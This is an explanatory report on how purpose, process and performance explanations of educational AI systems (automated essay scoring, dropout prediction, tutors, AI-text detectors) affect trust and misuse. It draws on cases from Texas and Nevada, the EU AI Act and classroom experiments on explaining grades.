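# Explaining educational AI systems to students, instructors and administrators, and what it does to trust and misuse

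## The systems, the people they affect and the two claims to be tested

Schools and universities use software to grade essays, predict who will drop out, pick a student's next exercise, answer questions about homework and estimate whether a chatbot wrote an essay. Most of these programs rely on machine learning, which finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. Administrators buy the systems and set the rules for their use, instructors act on the output, and students are often assessed by systems they did not choose.

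Explanation is a common remedy for the unease this causes. A purpose explanation covers why a system exists and what its makers do and do not intend it for. A process explanation covers how the system turns its inputs into an output. Performance information consists of figures on how often the system is right, for whom and under what conditions. A purpose explanation is the easiest kind of explanation to give because it takes only a paragraph and reveals no trade secrets. People commonly expect it to increase trust and reduce misuse. Both expectations are plausible, but they partly conflict.

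### Five systems and who bears their errors

Texas uses automated grading on the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), the state tests that students take from third grade into high school. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), a scoring engine first scores every written answer in English. Human scorers then rescore at least a quarter of the answers, as well as unusual answers and those on the border between two scores. A human score overrides the engine's. The engine is trained on answers that people have already scored, and the agency requires it to agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one another. Texas automated the scoring to save money. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) quotes an agency spokesperson who put the extra cost of scoring by hand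 at $15 million to $20 million a year.

A wrong score affects the student first and then the school, because Texas rates schools and districts from A to F partly on these tests. According to The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* (2026), rescoring raised the results of 38 campuses in the Arlington district in December 2025 and lifted some from an F to a D. By then the state had begun taking over districts because of low scores, four of them between October and May. A student or parent who doubts a score has to go through the district, because only its testing staff can request a rescore. There is a fee, which the agency waives if the score changes.

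Districts filed 2,758 such requests for reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 a year later and 64,489 in spring 2026, as Menchaca reports. The last round raised more than 13,300 scores, about one for every five requests. Districts choose which answers to send in, and human scorers had given 42% of the scores that went up, so this share doesn't measure the engine's error rate. The engine had given the other 58%, but it was also the only scorer for up to three quarters of all answers. Errors can also favor the student. *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports research finding that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, mark generously, though the Texas engine is an older and narrower kind of program. Hardly anyone appeals against a mark that is too high, so a count of appeals misses most of these errors.

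An early-warning system is a model that predicts which students may fail or drop out. Nevada's comes from Infinite Campus, a company that sells student-records software. According to *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025), the program compares about 70 data points on a student, covering grades, attendance, behavior and economic stability, with the records of earlier students. It then produces a "GRAD score" for the student's chance of graduating on time. Students with scores in the lowest fifth statewide count as at risk. That group included 46% of Nevada's Black students and 9% of its white students.

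With such a system, school staff ordinarily see the prediction and decide whether to step in. Wisconsin's schools, for instance, got a list of their students twice a year, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), until the state paused its system in October 2023. A student the model misses may get no help, while one it wrongly flags may get help that another child needed more, or a label that affects how teachers treat them.

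Exercise recommendation has lower stakes and gives the student more control. Alfredo, Echeverria and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centred Learning Analytics and AI in Education*, reviewed 108 papers and sorted the systems in them by degree of automation and user control. Most recommenders were high in both. One of them, by Khosravi and colleagues, combines students' opinions of learning materials with a machine-learning model to judge which materials are good. The student can accept or ignore a suggestion, and loses perhaps an hour by following a poor one. The loss is hard to notice, though, because nobody sees the better exercise that the system didn't suggest. Automated grading, by contrast, is high in automation but low in user control. Users seldom helped to design systems of that type, and only 4% of the studies had teachers or students actively shaping one.

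With a chatbot tutor, the student handles nearly everything. Khan Academy's Khanmigo, for example, answers a question about a math problem with hints and further questions. Its makers built in a guardrail, a restriction inside the system, against simply giving the solution. The student reads the reply and acts on it within seconds, usually before any teacher has seen it, and learns a wrong method if the reply is wrong.

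AI-text detectors reverse this. Turnitin, whose software many universities already used to find copied text, offers one that estimates what share of an essay a language model wrote. The instructor sees the percentage and decides whether to open a misconduct case, but a false alarm harms the student. Even if a detector wrongly flagged only one honest essay in a hundred, a university that checked 5,000 honest essays would have about 50 innocent students under suspicion.

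When a grade or a detector's flag is wrong, the person who acted on it is usually not the one who suffers the consequences. A student using an AI tutor or a recommender, however, both acts on its output and suffers from its mistakes. Trust therefore means different things to different people, even when they are looking at the same number.

### What trust rests on

The most influential account of trust in machines is Lee and See's 2004 research review, *Trust in automation*. They define trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that a system will help achieve their goals when they are uncertain and could be harmed. Reliance is behavior, such as accepting, checking or ignoring the system's output. Researchers tend to measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by watching choices. Trust and reliance can differ. A student who thinks the Texas engine is worthless still has to accept its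 score, and a lecturer with 150 essays to grade in one evening may accept the results of a detector they only half believe. Lee and See list workload, time pressure and self-confidence among the factors that affect how far trust determines reliance.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the system can do. People can trust a system too much or too little, and Lee and See's first design recommendation is to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". This is a reason to doubt any study that treats a higher trust score as a success in itself.

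Lee and See argue that trust has three bases: performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). For an early-warning system like Nevada's, a school might put them this way, with an invented figure in the sentence on performance:

- Performance: "Of every 100 ninth-graders in the at-risk group four years ago, 55 did not graduate on time."
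- Process: "The program compares about 70 facts about a student, such as grades and attendance, with the records of earlier students."
- Purpose: "The score is there to help staff find students who may need support to graduate, and nobody should use it to grade or discipline anyone."

We trust a friend partly because we think the friend means well by us. A machine has no intentions, but its designers had a purpose in mind, and knowing that purpose can support trust in the machine as goodwill supports trust in a friend. Lee and See suggest that whether people credit a machine with good intentions often depends on whether someone has told them what the designers intended. Operators who have been told will tend to trust the system to achieve the goals it was built for.

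Lee and See drew this theory from earlier literature, much of it about trust between people, and ran no experiment to test it. The closest evidence they cite is a 1996 process-control study by Muir and Moray, in which operators who had a written description of the automation's purpose began with high purpose-based trust. Lee and See use this finding to argue about the order in which the kinds of trust develop. They do not report how operators without a description fared, which is the comparison needed here.

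The idea also may not fully carry over to schools. The operators in this literature could mostly switch off the automation and take over by hand, whereas students cannot take over the grading of their own essays. And if a system's purpose builds trust through goodwill, the listener has to like that purpose. "This engine saves the state up to $20 million a year" is a true explanation of the Texas system's purpose, but it probably wouldn't reassure a tenth-grader. The same goes for telling students that a detector is meant to catch them.

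A new user has no experience of a system's performance, so early trust may rest on its stated purpose alone, and Lee and See note that trust with a single basis tends to be fragile. If the first grade is lower than the student expected (an expectation violation), the student's experience no longer fits the stated purpose, and Lee and See think that kind of mismatch does particular damage. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, told Menchaca that rescoring requests rose because more districts had learned about the automated scoring and the review process. Her remark suggests that people contested the system more after learning more about it, but it is at most a hint about the effect of purpose explanations because it concerns awareness in general.

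### Misuse, disuse and the two claims

The usual terms for inappropriate reliance, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of how people work with automation. Misuse is over-reliance, as when someone stops checking a machine that still needs it. Disuse is neglecting automation or using it too little, and they named false alarms as a common cause. Designers often set an alarm without considering how rare the thing it detects is, and people learn to ignore it. The disuse that matters for schools is rejecting a system that would have helped. For example, an instructor who has seen a detector flag two honest students may never open its reports again, including the accurate ones.

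For schools, "misuse" has to cover more than Parasuraman and Riley's over-reliance. The additional kinds depend on a system's intended use, which is the tasks, users and conditions for which its maker designed and tested it. (European law defines a related term, "intended purpose", in its own way.) A purpose statement is a written record of the intended use, the excluded uses and the known limits. Over-reliance happens within the intended use, when people accept wrong outputs. For example, a counselor using a system made for counselors might not help a struggling student because the student's GRAD score looks fine. Off-purpose use is when an individual uses a system for some other task, such as a teacher looking up dropout scores to decide who gets into an honors class, or a student trying to get an essay out of a math tutor.

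Repurposing is the institutional version, in which a school or a state uses a system or its data for a new kind of decision. Nevada did this with the GRAD score, which came from a type of early-warning tool that schools had used for years. The state has had a contract with Infinite Campus since 2016, according to Education Week (2024). Nevada then added the score to its school funding formula. In fiscal year 2025, a school got an extra $3,294 for each at-risk student who was not already funded under another category, such as English learner. The new definition of "at-risk" cut the state's count by more than 200,000 students, to about 63,000, the Hawaii Tribune-Herald reported.

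The prediction stayed the same, but it was now used to distribute money rather than to prompt counselors. The Nevada Independent gives the cutoff as 72 on a scale from 50 to 150. A counselor can help both a student with a 72 and one with a 73, but the formula pays for only one of them. Counselors can also cope easily with a list of names that changes every autumn, but Tanner and colleagues found large changes from one year to the next in who counted as at risk, and warned that this could make school budgets harder to plan. In the score's favor, they found that it picks out need more narrowly than poverty measures do, and that 60% of at-risk students were at the lowest level in English on the state test, against 26% of the rest. Repurposing a score can turn out well, but it needs a new justification, because evidence that the score works as a prompt for counselors doesn't show that it works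 for distributing money.

The trust claim is that people who receive a purpose explanation trust the system more than they would have without one. The misuse claim is that they misuse the system less, whether by over-reliance, off-purpose use or repurposing.

They can conflict. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time, and a teacher accepts 60% of its outputs without being able to tell the right ones from the wrong ones. The teacher accepts a wrong output in 18% of cases (0.6 × 0.3) and rejects a right one in 28% (0.4 × 0.7). If a purpose explanation raises the teacher's trust and acceptance rises to 80%, rejections of right outputs fall to 14%, but acceptances of wrong ones rise to 24%. In general, if a person who can't tell right outputs from wrong ones accepts a share *a* of them, and a share *p* are right, over-reliance is *a*(1 − *p*) and disuse is (1 − *a*)*p*, so raising *a* always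 reduces disuse and increases over-reliance.

Teachers can avoid this conflict if they accept right outputs more often than wrong ones, but to do that they need some idea of when the system fails. "Do not use this score for students who joined the school this term" gives them some of that information, while "This score helps staff find students who need support" gives them none. A purpose explanation that names its exclusions might therefore reduce over-reliance where one without them would increase it. The conflict is also not inevitable, since trust does not fully determine reliance, and a teacher who initially trusted the system too little may gain more from the extra acceptance than they lose.

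Explanation may well affect off-purpose use differently. Lee and See's claim concerns trust in a system to achieve the goals it was designed for, so it gives no reason to expect more trust outside those goals. A teacher who did not know that a dropout score is no guide to honors placement may stop using it that way once told. A student who wants the tutor to write the essay presumably already knows that this is not its purpose. Nevada's officials had worked with Infinite Campus for years before they tied money to its score, so it seems unlikely that a clearer statement of the score's purpose would have stopped them.

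## Writing down what the system is for

The wording of a system's purpose statement matters a lot for people who would keep to the intended use if they knew what it was. The best time to write the statement is before anyone designs a screen, because several of its parts determine what the screens must contain. For example, if the statement says that a teacher may override a prediction, the software needs a button for that. A team that writes the statement afterwards is likely to describe whatever it has built.

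### The eight parts

The statement starts with the decision that the system supports. A decision involves a person, a date and at least two options. "Identify at-risk students" isn't a decision, because nobody has to do anything differently as a result. A drafter can test the wording by completing the sentence "On [date], [person] uses the output to choose between [A] and [B]." A school that can't complete it probably isn't ready to buy the system.

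The intended users are the people who see the output, and the people affected are those whose treatment depends on it. An early-warning system also affects students it does not flag, because a tutoring place they needed may go to someone else. The test conditions are the students, schools and years on which the maker tested the system.

Some uses belong on the list of exclusions because the system does them badly, such as making predictions about a student who arrived last week. Others would be wrong even if the prediction were perfect, such as punishing a student for a failure that hasn't happened yet. Giving the reason beside each exclusion helps readers judge cases the drafters did not think of.

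A written statement of what a system is for should give its known errors as numbers of people. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, show why with an invented system that predicts which of 1,000 students will fail their final physics exam. Fifty students fail, and the system flags 80, including 30 of those who fail. It is right about 930 students, so a vendor could truthfully advertise 93% accuracy. Yet it misses 20 of the 50 failures, and 50 of its 80 warnings are false alarms. A program that predicted a pass for everybody would be 95% accurate but would identify no failing students. These figures are also averages, and Kieser and colleagues point out that a teacher deciding about one student needs to know how uncertain that student's prediction is. A written statement can't supply this, so the system has to show it on screen with each prediction.

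The last two parts state who can override the output and how to appeal it. Both should name a role, because a parent who reads only that "staff may review results" doesn't know whom to call. The appeal should also have a deadline.

### From "supports student success" to a usable statement

Suppose a high school buys the physics system, and the brochure gives its purpose as "supports student success". Here are some things that people at the school might then do:

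- A teacher keeps flagged students out of next year's advanced course, to spare them a failure.
- The head of physics advises flagged students not to sit the exam, which also raises the school's pass rate.
- The principal compares teachers by how many of their students the system flags.
- A counselor with too many students stops checking on anyone without a flag.

All four could claim in good faith to be supporting student success. The counselor's mistake is over-reliance, and the other three cases look like off-purpose use or repurposing. But nobody can show that those three are misuse, because a purpose this vague doesn't define an intended use for them to depart from.

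A rewritten statement might read as follows. The error figures are those of Kieser and colleagues, and the other details are invented.

- Decision supported: In the second week of February, a physics teacher and a counselor use the list of flagged students to decide whom to invite to weekly tutoring. Tutoring is voluntary, and any student may ask for a place.
- Intended users: Physics teachers and counselors, for their own students only.
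- People affected: Every student taking physics, including those without a flag, who may miss out on a place.
- Test conditions: 1,000 students at this district's high schools who took the same exam in earlier years. Nobody has tested the system on students who joined after December or on any other subject.
- Excluded uses: Grades, course placement, entry to the exam, discipline and the evaluation of teachers. The system predicts one exam and does not measure ability, effort or teaching. Any use that does not appear under "decision supported" is also excluded until the school has approved a new statement.
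- Known errors: Of 50 students who failed, the system missed 20. Of 80 students it flagged, 50 passed. The absence of a flag does not mean that a student is safe.
- Override: The teacher or the counselor can add any student to the invitation list or take any student off it.
- Appeal: A student or parent can ask the counselor to show them the flag, correct the data behind it or remove it. The counselor answers within ten school days, and the deputy principal settles disputes.

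The statement now covers all four uses above. The teacher, the head of physics and the principal are each proposing something on the excluded list, and the counselor will find a warning in the note on known errors. The catch-all at the end of the exclusions matters more than the list, since no list is complete. For example, the statement doesn't mention a football coach who wants to bench flagged players, but the catch-all excludes that use.

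The draft still leaves some cases unclear, such as whether the counselor may phone the parents of flagged students. One reader might treat the call as part of the invitation and another as a new use. An easy way to find such gaps is to give the draft and a dozen proposed uses to two people who did not write it, have each mark every use as allowed or not, and rewrite the passages that led them to disagree.

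### Model cards

Published statements of intended use largely go back to model cards, standard summaries that developers release with a trained model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced them in 2019, according to *MetaGAI* (2026). *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) reproduces their template, which has a section on intended use with entries for primary intended uses, primary intended users and out-of-scope use cases. Other sections cover performance, test data and caveats. The template has an entry for where to send questions about the model, but none for who can override the model's output or how an affected person can appeal. This omission makes sense because the developer who writes the card can't know which school will use the model.

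Developers fill in the template unevenly. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined 100 cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. More than 90% described the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, while roughly 60% covered out-of-scope uses. The cards often mentioned limitations but seldom described them in detail. Information about usage appeared under 97 different headings, so a reader familiar with one card may not find the same section in the next.

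Popular models do not seem to do much better. A keyword search in *Learning From the Best* (2026) found material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular model cards, but it counted a single line the same as a full page. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reviews earlier research and finds that documentation tends to cover intended use but is weak on limitations and evaluation. Limitations matter more than intended use for preventing over-reliance, because a teacher needs to know them to tell when to doubt an output.

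It is much less clear whether anybody reads the cards, because these studies counted what the cards contain and did not observe readers. It seems especially doubtful that teachers read them, since they may never learn the name of the model their tutoring software runs on.

### The EU AI Act

A model card is voluntary, but in the European Union the wording of a purpose can decide which legal duties apply. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. In education, four intended uses make a system high-risk:

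- deciding on admission, or assigning people to schools, programs or courses
- evaluating learning outcomes
- assessing what level of education a person should receive or can enter
- monitoring students for prohibited behavior during tests

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) offer a non-binding reading of this list, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Under the draft, evaluating learning outcomes covers only assessment that counts toward a grade or qualification. An essay-grading engine is therefore high-risk if its scores count, even when a teacher confirms every score, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. Adaptive exercises and tutors that give feedback aren't covered, but a learning assistant is covered if it writes unit reports that the teacher uses for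 grades.

The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page puts plagiarism checks on homework outside the high-risk class because they don't monitor anyone during a test. AI-text detectors probably fall outside it for the same reason, although a detector's flag can lead to a misconduct case.

Whether an early-warning system is high-risk depends on its purpose. The draft generally excludes learning analytics that give teachers insights into students' progress, so the physics system with the rewritten statement would probably not be high-risk. The same software would be high-risk if the school used it for course placement. Before the draft appeared, Kieser and colleagues took the Act to impose duties on all educational AI and asked for finer categories, which the draft goes a good way toward supplying.

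The Act defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider (the company that supplies the system) intends, including its context and conditions. Sales materials, instructions and technical documents all count as evidence of it. If the provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission's draft treats those uses as part of the purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service doesn't help if the marketing promotes the excluded use. A company that sold the physics system in Europe with a description as vague as "support student success" could therefore be treated as having sold a high-risk placement tool.

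"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use that falls outside a system's intended purpose but that a provider could expect from ordinary human behavior. For example, a teacher might consult dropout scores when choosing students for an honors class. The definition doesn't cover over-reliance, which the Act addresses in its rules on human oversight. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much.

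Once a system counts as high-risk, Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that set out the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy, the circumstances that could create risks (including foreseeable misuse), and the measures for human oversight. These instructions cover much of a purpose statement, but not the route for appeals. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the school or university, to use the system according to those instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and tell people if it makes or helps make decisions about them.

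Article 86 gives those people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on the system's output significantly affects them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The explanation mostly covers process and comes after the decision.

If a deployer changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, Article 25 makes the deployer a provider, with a provider's obligations. A school that turned the physics flags into a placement tool would have to do testing and documentation that few schools could manage. But Article 25 probably wouldn't apply if the new purpose were dividing money among schools, as Nevada did with its dropout score, because that is not one of the four high-risk uses.

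Most of this does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed the high-risk rules for education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards for providers to follow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last revised in October 2026, lists only one such standard as published.

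A provider that has lawfully sold at least one copy of a system before December 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which presumably include many of those in state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

The amendment postponed the duties of providers and deployers but not Article 86, the right to an explanation, so students have formally had that right since 2 August 2026. But it concerns decisions based on high-risk systems, and because the rules that make a system high-risk don't apply yet, a student who invoked it today would probably not succeed.

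### England's product safety standards

England's Department for Education published *Generative AI* (2025), a set of product safety standards specifically for schools, in January 2025 and updated it a year later. Under the standards, suppliers should state each product's intended purpose, its subject, the age of the learners, and whether it suits learners with special educational needs. They should also choose the product's use cases from a list of eight, review its purpose whenever they add a feature, and support their claims with evidence. They should make the intended use clear to "all users, educators and purchasers" and have a formal complaints mechanism.

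The review after each new feature is a good idea that schools could copy into their contracts, because a tutor that gains an essay-writing mode has in effect gained a new purpose. The list of use cases is less helpful, because "assessment and analytics" covers both marking a practice quiz, which the EU treats as low risk, and grading an exam, which it treats as high risk. The section on stated purpose in *Generative AI* also doesn't require suppliers to state excluded uses or error rates, so a supplier could follow it without answering the teacher with the advanced course. The standards cover only generative AI, so they don't apply to conventional models that predict dropout. The department is now working with the University of Oxford, which has invited imagined examples of what the standards mean in practice in its *Call for Submissions*.

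### How the statement shrinks on its way to the student

Even a complete statement tends to lose detail as people pass it on. The maker of the physics system might write twenty pages, including the test conditions and all the error counts. The administrator who buys the system adds what the maker couldn't know, such as who handles appeals, and cuts the rest to a page. "93% accurate" may be the only figure left. The teacher sees the line "These students may benefit from tutoring" above a list of names. The student gets an email that says, "We have selected you for extra support in physics."

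Each cut is reasonable, because twenty pages is too much to send a student, but together the cuts leave the student unaware that the system made a prediction and that most such predictions are false alarms. The law would do little to prevent this even if the system were high-risk. Article 26 requires a school to tell students that it is using a high-risk system on them. A recital, which guides the reading of the Act but creates no duty, adds that the notice should include the purpose and the type of decision, but neither mentions errors. England's standards ask for clarity to users, so they may not cover a student whom the system flags but who never uses it.

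A school can limit the loss by writing the short versions together with the long one and deciding in advance what each must keep: the decision, the exclusion that this reader is most likely to run into, the error that matters most to them and a person to ask. For the teacher, the important error is the missed student, so the line above the names could become: "Use this list only for tutoring invitations. It misses two in five students who fail, so add anyone you are worried about, and send questions to the counselor." For the student it is the false alarm:

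"A computer program suggested inviting you to physics tutoring. Most students it picks would pass anyway. It doesn't affect your grade or the courses you can take. You can say no, and your counselor can show you the information it used or take your name off the list."

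## Explaining an automated grade to students

Students mostly see an explanation of a grading system when they get a grade from it. Those who are happy with the grade have little reason to read it, while those who expected a better grade want to know what went wrong. In the best-known experiment on explaining grades, from Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016), the results depended on whether students had expected a better grade.

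The idea came from an incident in a university class. Each teaching assistant had graded all the homework for some students, and some assistants were harsher than others. Students were upset when they noticed, but calmed down when the instructor promised to correct the grades statistically. They became upset again when the instructor announced the original grades alongside the corrected ones.

### Kizilcec's experiment

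Kizilcec recreated the situation in an online course where learners graded one another's essays. A program combined the peers' grades into a final grade, correcting for graders who were too generous, too harsh or unreliable. All 103 learners in the analysis got a grade computed in this way, and chance decided which of three explanations came with it:

- 39 learners read one sentence, which gave the grade and described it as the one their peers had given.
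- 34 read that the program had started from the peers' grades and adjusted them for bias and accuracy. The text named the statistical method and added that the adjustment allowed for easy and harsh graders.
- 30 read the same text and also saw each peer's original grade and how the program had changed it.

On the same page, the learners rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. The learners had also graded their own essays, and Kizilcec counted a grade as an expectation violation if it was more than two points below the learner's self-assigned grade.

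| Explanation | Mean trust, grade below expectation | Mean trust, other learners |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Procedure and peers' grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

The explanations had no overall effect on trust (p = 0.42, where researchers usually look for a value below 0.05), but they changed the gap in trust between disappointed learners and the others. Disappointed learners who had read one sentence or seen all the grades trusted the grading over a point less than the others, while those who had read only about the procedure trusted it just as much.

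Kizilcec explains this using procedural justice theory, which holds that people can accept a bad outcome if they think the procedure behind it was fair. In his account, disappointed learners look for a reason, and the middle text gave them one by describing the procedure. Seeing the peers' grades as well drew their attention back to the outcome. The grades may also have confused learners, since those who saw them rated their own understanding lower than those who read only about the procedure.

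The middle condition looks less impressive on a closer reading of the table. Between the first row and the second, the gap shrank by 1.18 points, 0.70 from higher trust among disappointed learners and 0.48 from lower trust among everyone else. Kizilcec concludes that explanation made no difference to learners whose expectations were met, and their fall from 4.18 to 3.70 may well be chance, but the disappointed learners' rise from 3.02 to 3.72 may be too. The paper tests neither change directly. A rough calculation from its means and standard deviations, assuming 17 learners in each of the six groups, gives a p-value of about 0.1 for each change and about 0.02 for the disappointed learners' drop from 3.72 to 2.77. So the experiment is better evidence that the peers' grades lowered trust among disappointed learners than that the procedural text raised it.

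Kizilcec's study also can't separate the effect of telling learners why their grades were adjusted from the effect of telling them how, because the middle text explained both the purpose (removing the graders' bias) and the method. Kizilcec suspects that presenting the adjustment as a fair way to reduce bias was necessary for a good reaction, so a version that gave only the purpose would have been very useful. All the results are ratings that learners gave within minutes of seeing a grade. Kizilcec didn't measure behavior, such as whether they contested the grade or submitted another essay.

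### One grade, three explanations

A simplified example with invented numbers shows what the learners were reacting to. A student who expected a 9 out of 10 gets a 7, an 8 and a 5 from three peers, for a mean of 6.67. By comparing each peer's grades with other people's grades for the same essays, the program has estimated that the first peer grades 0.5 points too high, the second 1 point too high and the third 1 point too low. It subtracts these biases:

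(7 − 0.5) + (8 − 1) + (5 + 1) = 6.5 + 7 + 6 = 19.5, and 19.5 ÷ 3 = 6.5

The real procedure also took account of how reliable each grader was and of the usual grades in the class. With only the bias correction, the student might read one of these:

- One sentence: "Your grade is 6.5. That is what your peers gave you."
- Procedure: "Your grade is 6.5. Some people grade more generously than others, and your grade shouldn't depend on who happened to get your essay. So a program estimates how generous each grader is and corrects for it."
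- Procedure and peers' grades: The same text, followed by "Grader 1 gave you a 7, which we counted as 6.5. Grader 2 gave you an 8, which we counted as 7. Grader 3 gave you a 5, which we counted as 6."

The one-sentence version isn't true, because the peers' grades average 6.67. Kizilcec's shortest text had the same flaw, so the experiment partly compared a longer explanation with a misleading one.

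The fullest version is accurate, but it gives the student plenty to be angry about. Grader 2 gave the essay an 8, close to the 9 the student had hoped for, and the program took a point off. This correction was supposed to protect the student, but it lowered the student's grade by 0.17 points. The student could also question whether Grader 2 was being generous or was right about this essay. Most people would accept the principle described in the procedural version, but the fullest version shows it being applied three times, and the student can dispute each application.

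If the program had estimated the third peer's harshness at 2 points instead of 1, the correction would instead have raised the student's final grade, to 6.83, and the same display would have shown this. Kizilcec does not report whether students reacted differently when the correction raised their grade than when it lowered it.

Losing trust can be reasonable. Three peer grades that differ by three points out of ten are weak evidence of what an essay is worth, and a student who sees them learns something true about peer grading. It would be wrong to hide the grades just to keep trust scores up. Kizilcec suggests letting people choose whether to find out more, which seems the right compromise, although the experiment did not test it.

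### Explaining graders that run on AI

In Kizilcec's course, people did the grading and a program only adjusted their grades. *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems on Student Trust and Motivation* (Conijn, Kahr and Snijders, 2023) tested explanations of a program that scores the essay itself. Some students read a full text on how the system works, and others read a statement of its accuracy. Neither explanation changed trust or motivation compared with no explanation. The difference between the grade students had estimated for themselves and the grade they got had a large influence. Violated expectations therefore mattered in both studies, but explaining the system helped only in Kizilcec's.

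By contrast, a 2026 conference poster, *The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring*, found that disclosing the SHAP mechanism raised learners' trust in an essay scorer built on a large language model. SHAP is a method for estimating how much each feature of an input contributed to an output.

*The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 155 students in an introductory programming course. The students described in plain English what short pieces of code did. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, graded the descriptions and suggested improvements. The 74 students in the control group knew only that an AI was grading them.

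The other 81 first read a statement about the grader. They learned that the course used it to give quicker feedback, that its developers had worked with earlier students' answers, and that it was about as accurate as human graders. They also learned that it judged the overall meaning of an answer and did not look for keywords. Because the grader was occasionally wrong, the statement advised them to reword a rejected answer and, if that failed, to change it more substantially. They then took a quiz, which they could retake, to check that they had understood. Each exercise then showed how many real answers the researchers had tested the grader on and how accurate it had been.

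Students who had read the explanation agreed more strongly that they had received accurate grading (0.90 on a scale from −2 to 2, against 0.59 in the control group; p = 0.027). But they were no more willing to let the system grade their exams (0.78 against 0.84), and they didn't like it any better. A similar share of those who commented in each group called it too strict (26% with the explanation, 30% without).

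The accuracy result is less certain than it looks, because Orgill and colleagues compared the groups on nine survey items and only this one had a p-value below 0.05. If the explanation had no effect on anything and the items were independent, nine tests would produce at least one such result 37% of the time (1 − 0.95⁹). A strict correction for nine tests would require a p-value below about 0.006, and the paper mentions no correction. In the result's favor, perceived accuracy was one of the outcomes the researchers intended to change, so they did not just pick the best of nine. But the students had just seen an accuracy figure beside every exercise, and some of them may only have been repeating it. Agreement with a statement also can't show calibration, since nobody knows which answer on a scale from −2 to 2 would match the grader's real accuracy.

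Both groups were fairly willing to have the system grade their exams, perhaps because they were used to automated grading and could already appeal to the course staff. Believing that the system was accurate did not make students want it used for high-stakes grading.

None of these experiments tests an explanation of the system's purpose on its own. Students in Orgill and colleagues' trial read half a sentence about purpose in a page about process and performance, and Conijn and colleagues tested explanations of process and accuracy. Research on grading therefore leaves open whether explaining a system's purpose affects trust, but it suggests that any effect of a sentence about purpose would be small compared with the effect of a disappointing grade.

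### What students believe about graders

Explanations may do more good by correcting false beliefs than by raising trust. Hsu, Li and colleagues (*Attitudes Surrounding an Imperfect AI Autograder*, 2021) surveyed or interviewed about 70 students in a programming course where an older, simpler program graded homework and exams. The instructor had told the class little except that the program used "NLP" (natural language processing) and was good but not perfect.

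More than three quarters of the students believed that the grading program checked their answers for keywords. They were partly right, because it scored words and pairs of neighboring words, but some of these lowered the score. One student wrote long answers to include as many keywords as possible, although longer answers mostly scored lower. Others memorized the model answers.

Students were also wrong about the program's mistakes. It marked 10% of correct answers wrong, but on average they guessed 48%. It marked 15% of wrong answers right, and 19 of the 22 interviewees had never considered that this could happen. The paper's figures imply that about 35 of every 100 answers were correct, which makes it possible to count what the students saw:

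| | Program marked it right | Program marked it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (35) | 31.5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answers (65) | 9.75 | 55.25 |

Of the roughly 59 answers the program marked wrong, 55 were wrong, so a bad mark was accurate 94% of the time. Of the roughly 41 it marked right, almost 10 were wrong, so a good mark was accurate only 76% of the time. On average, the students guessed 55% for a bad mark and 85% for a good one, so they trusted bad marks too little and good marks too much.

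This matters for fairness as well as for learning. Hsu and colleagues found that students who thought the program often rejected correct answers were more likely to call it unfair. That is only a correlation, but telling students the real figure takes little effort, and they are unlikely to find it out for themselves. In *Strategies for Deploying Unreliable AI Graders in High-Transparency High-Stakes Exams* (2020), Azad, Chen and colleagues found that students refused credit by a similar grader on an exam couldn't reliably tell whether it had made a mistake, even with the correct solution in front of them.

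In the course that Hsu and colleagues studied, staff also regraded every exam answer that the program marked wrong, but nobody had announced this. Some interviewees asked for this kind of check, unaware that it already existed. A single sentence about it would probably have reassured them more than any explanation of the algorithm.

### The errors nobody complains about

Li, Hsu and colleagues, in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (2023), studied what happens to learning when a grader passes a wrong answer or rejects a correct one. Students practiced on code questions and then answered slightly altered versions of them, in an online survey or an interview. To get enough grading errors, the researchers had some practice questions marked right or wrong regardless of what the student wrote.

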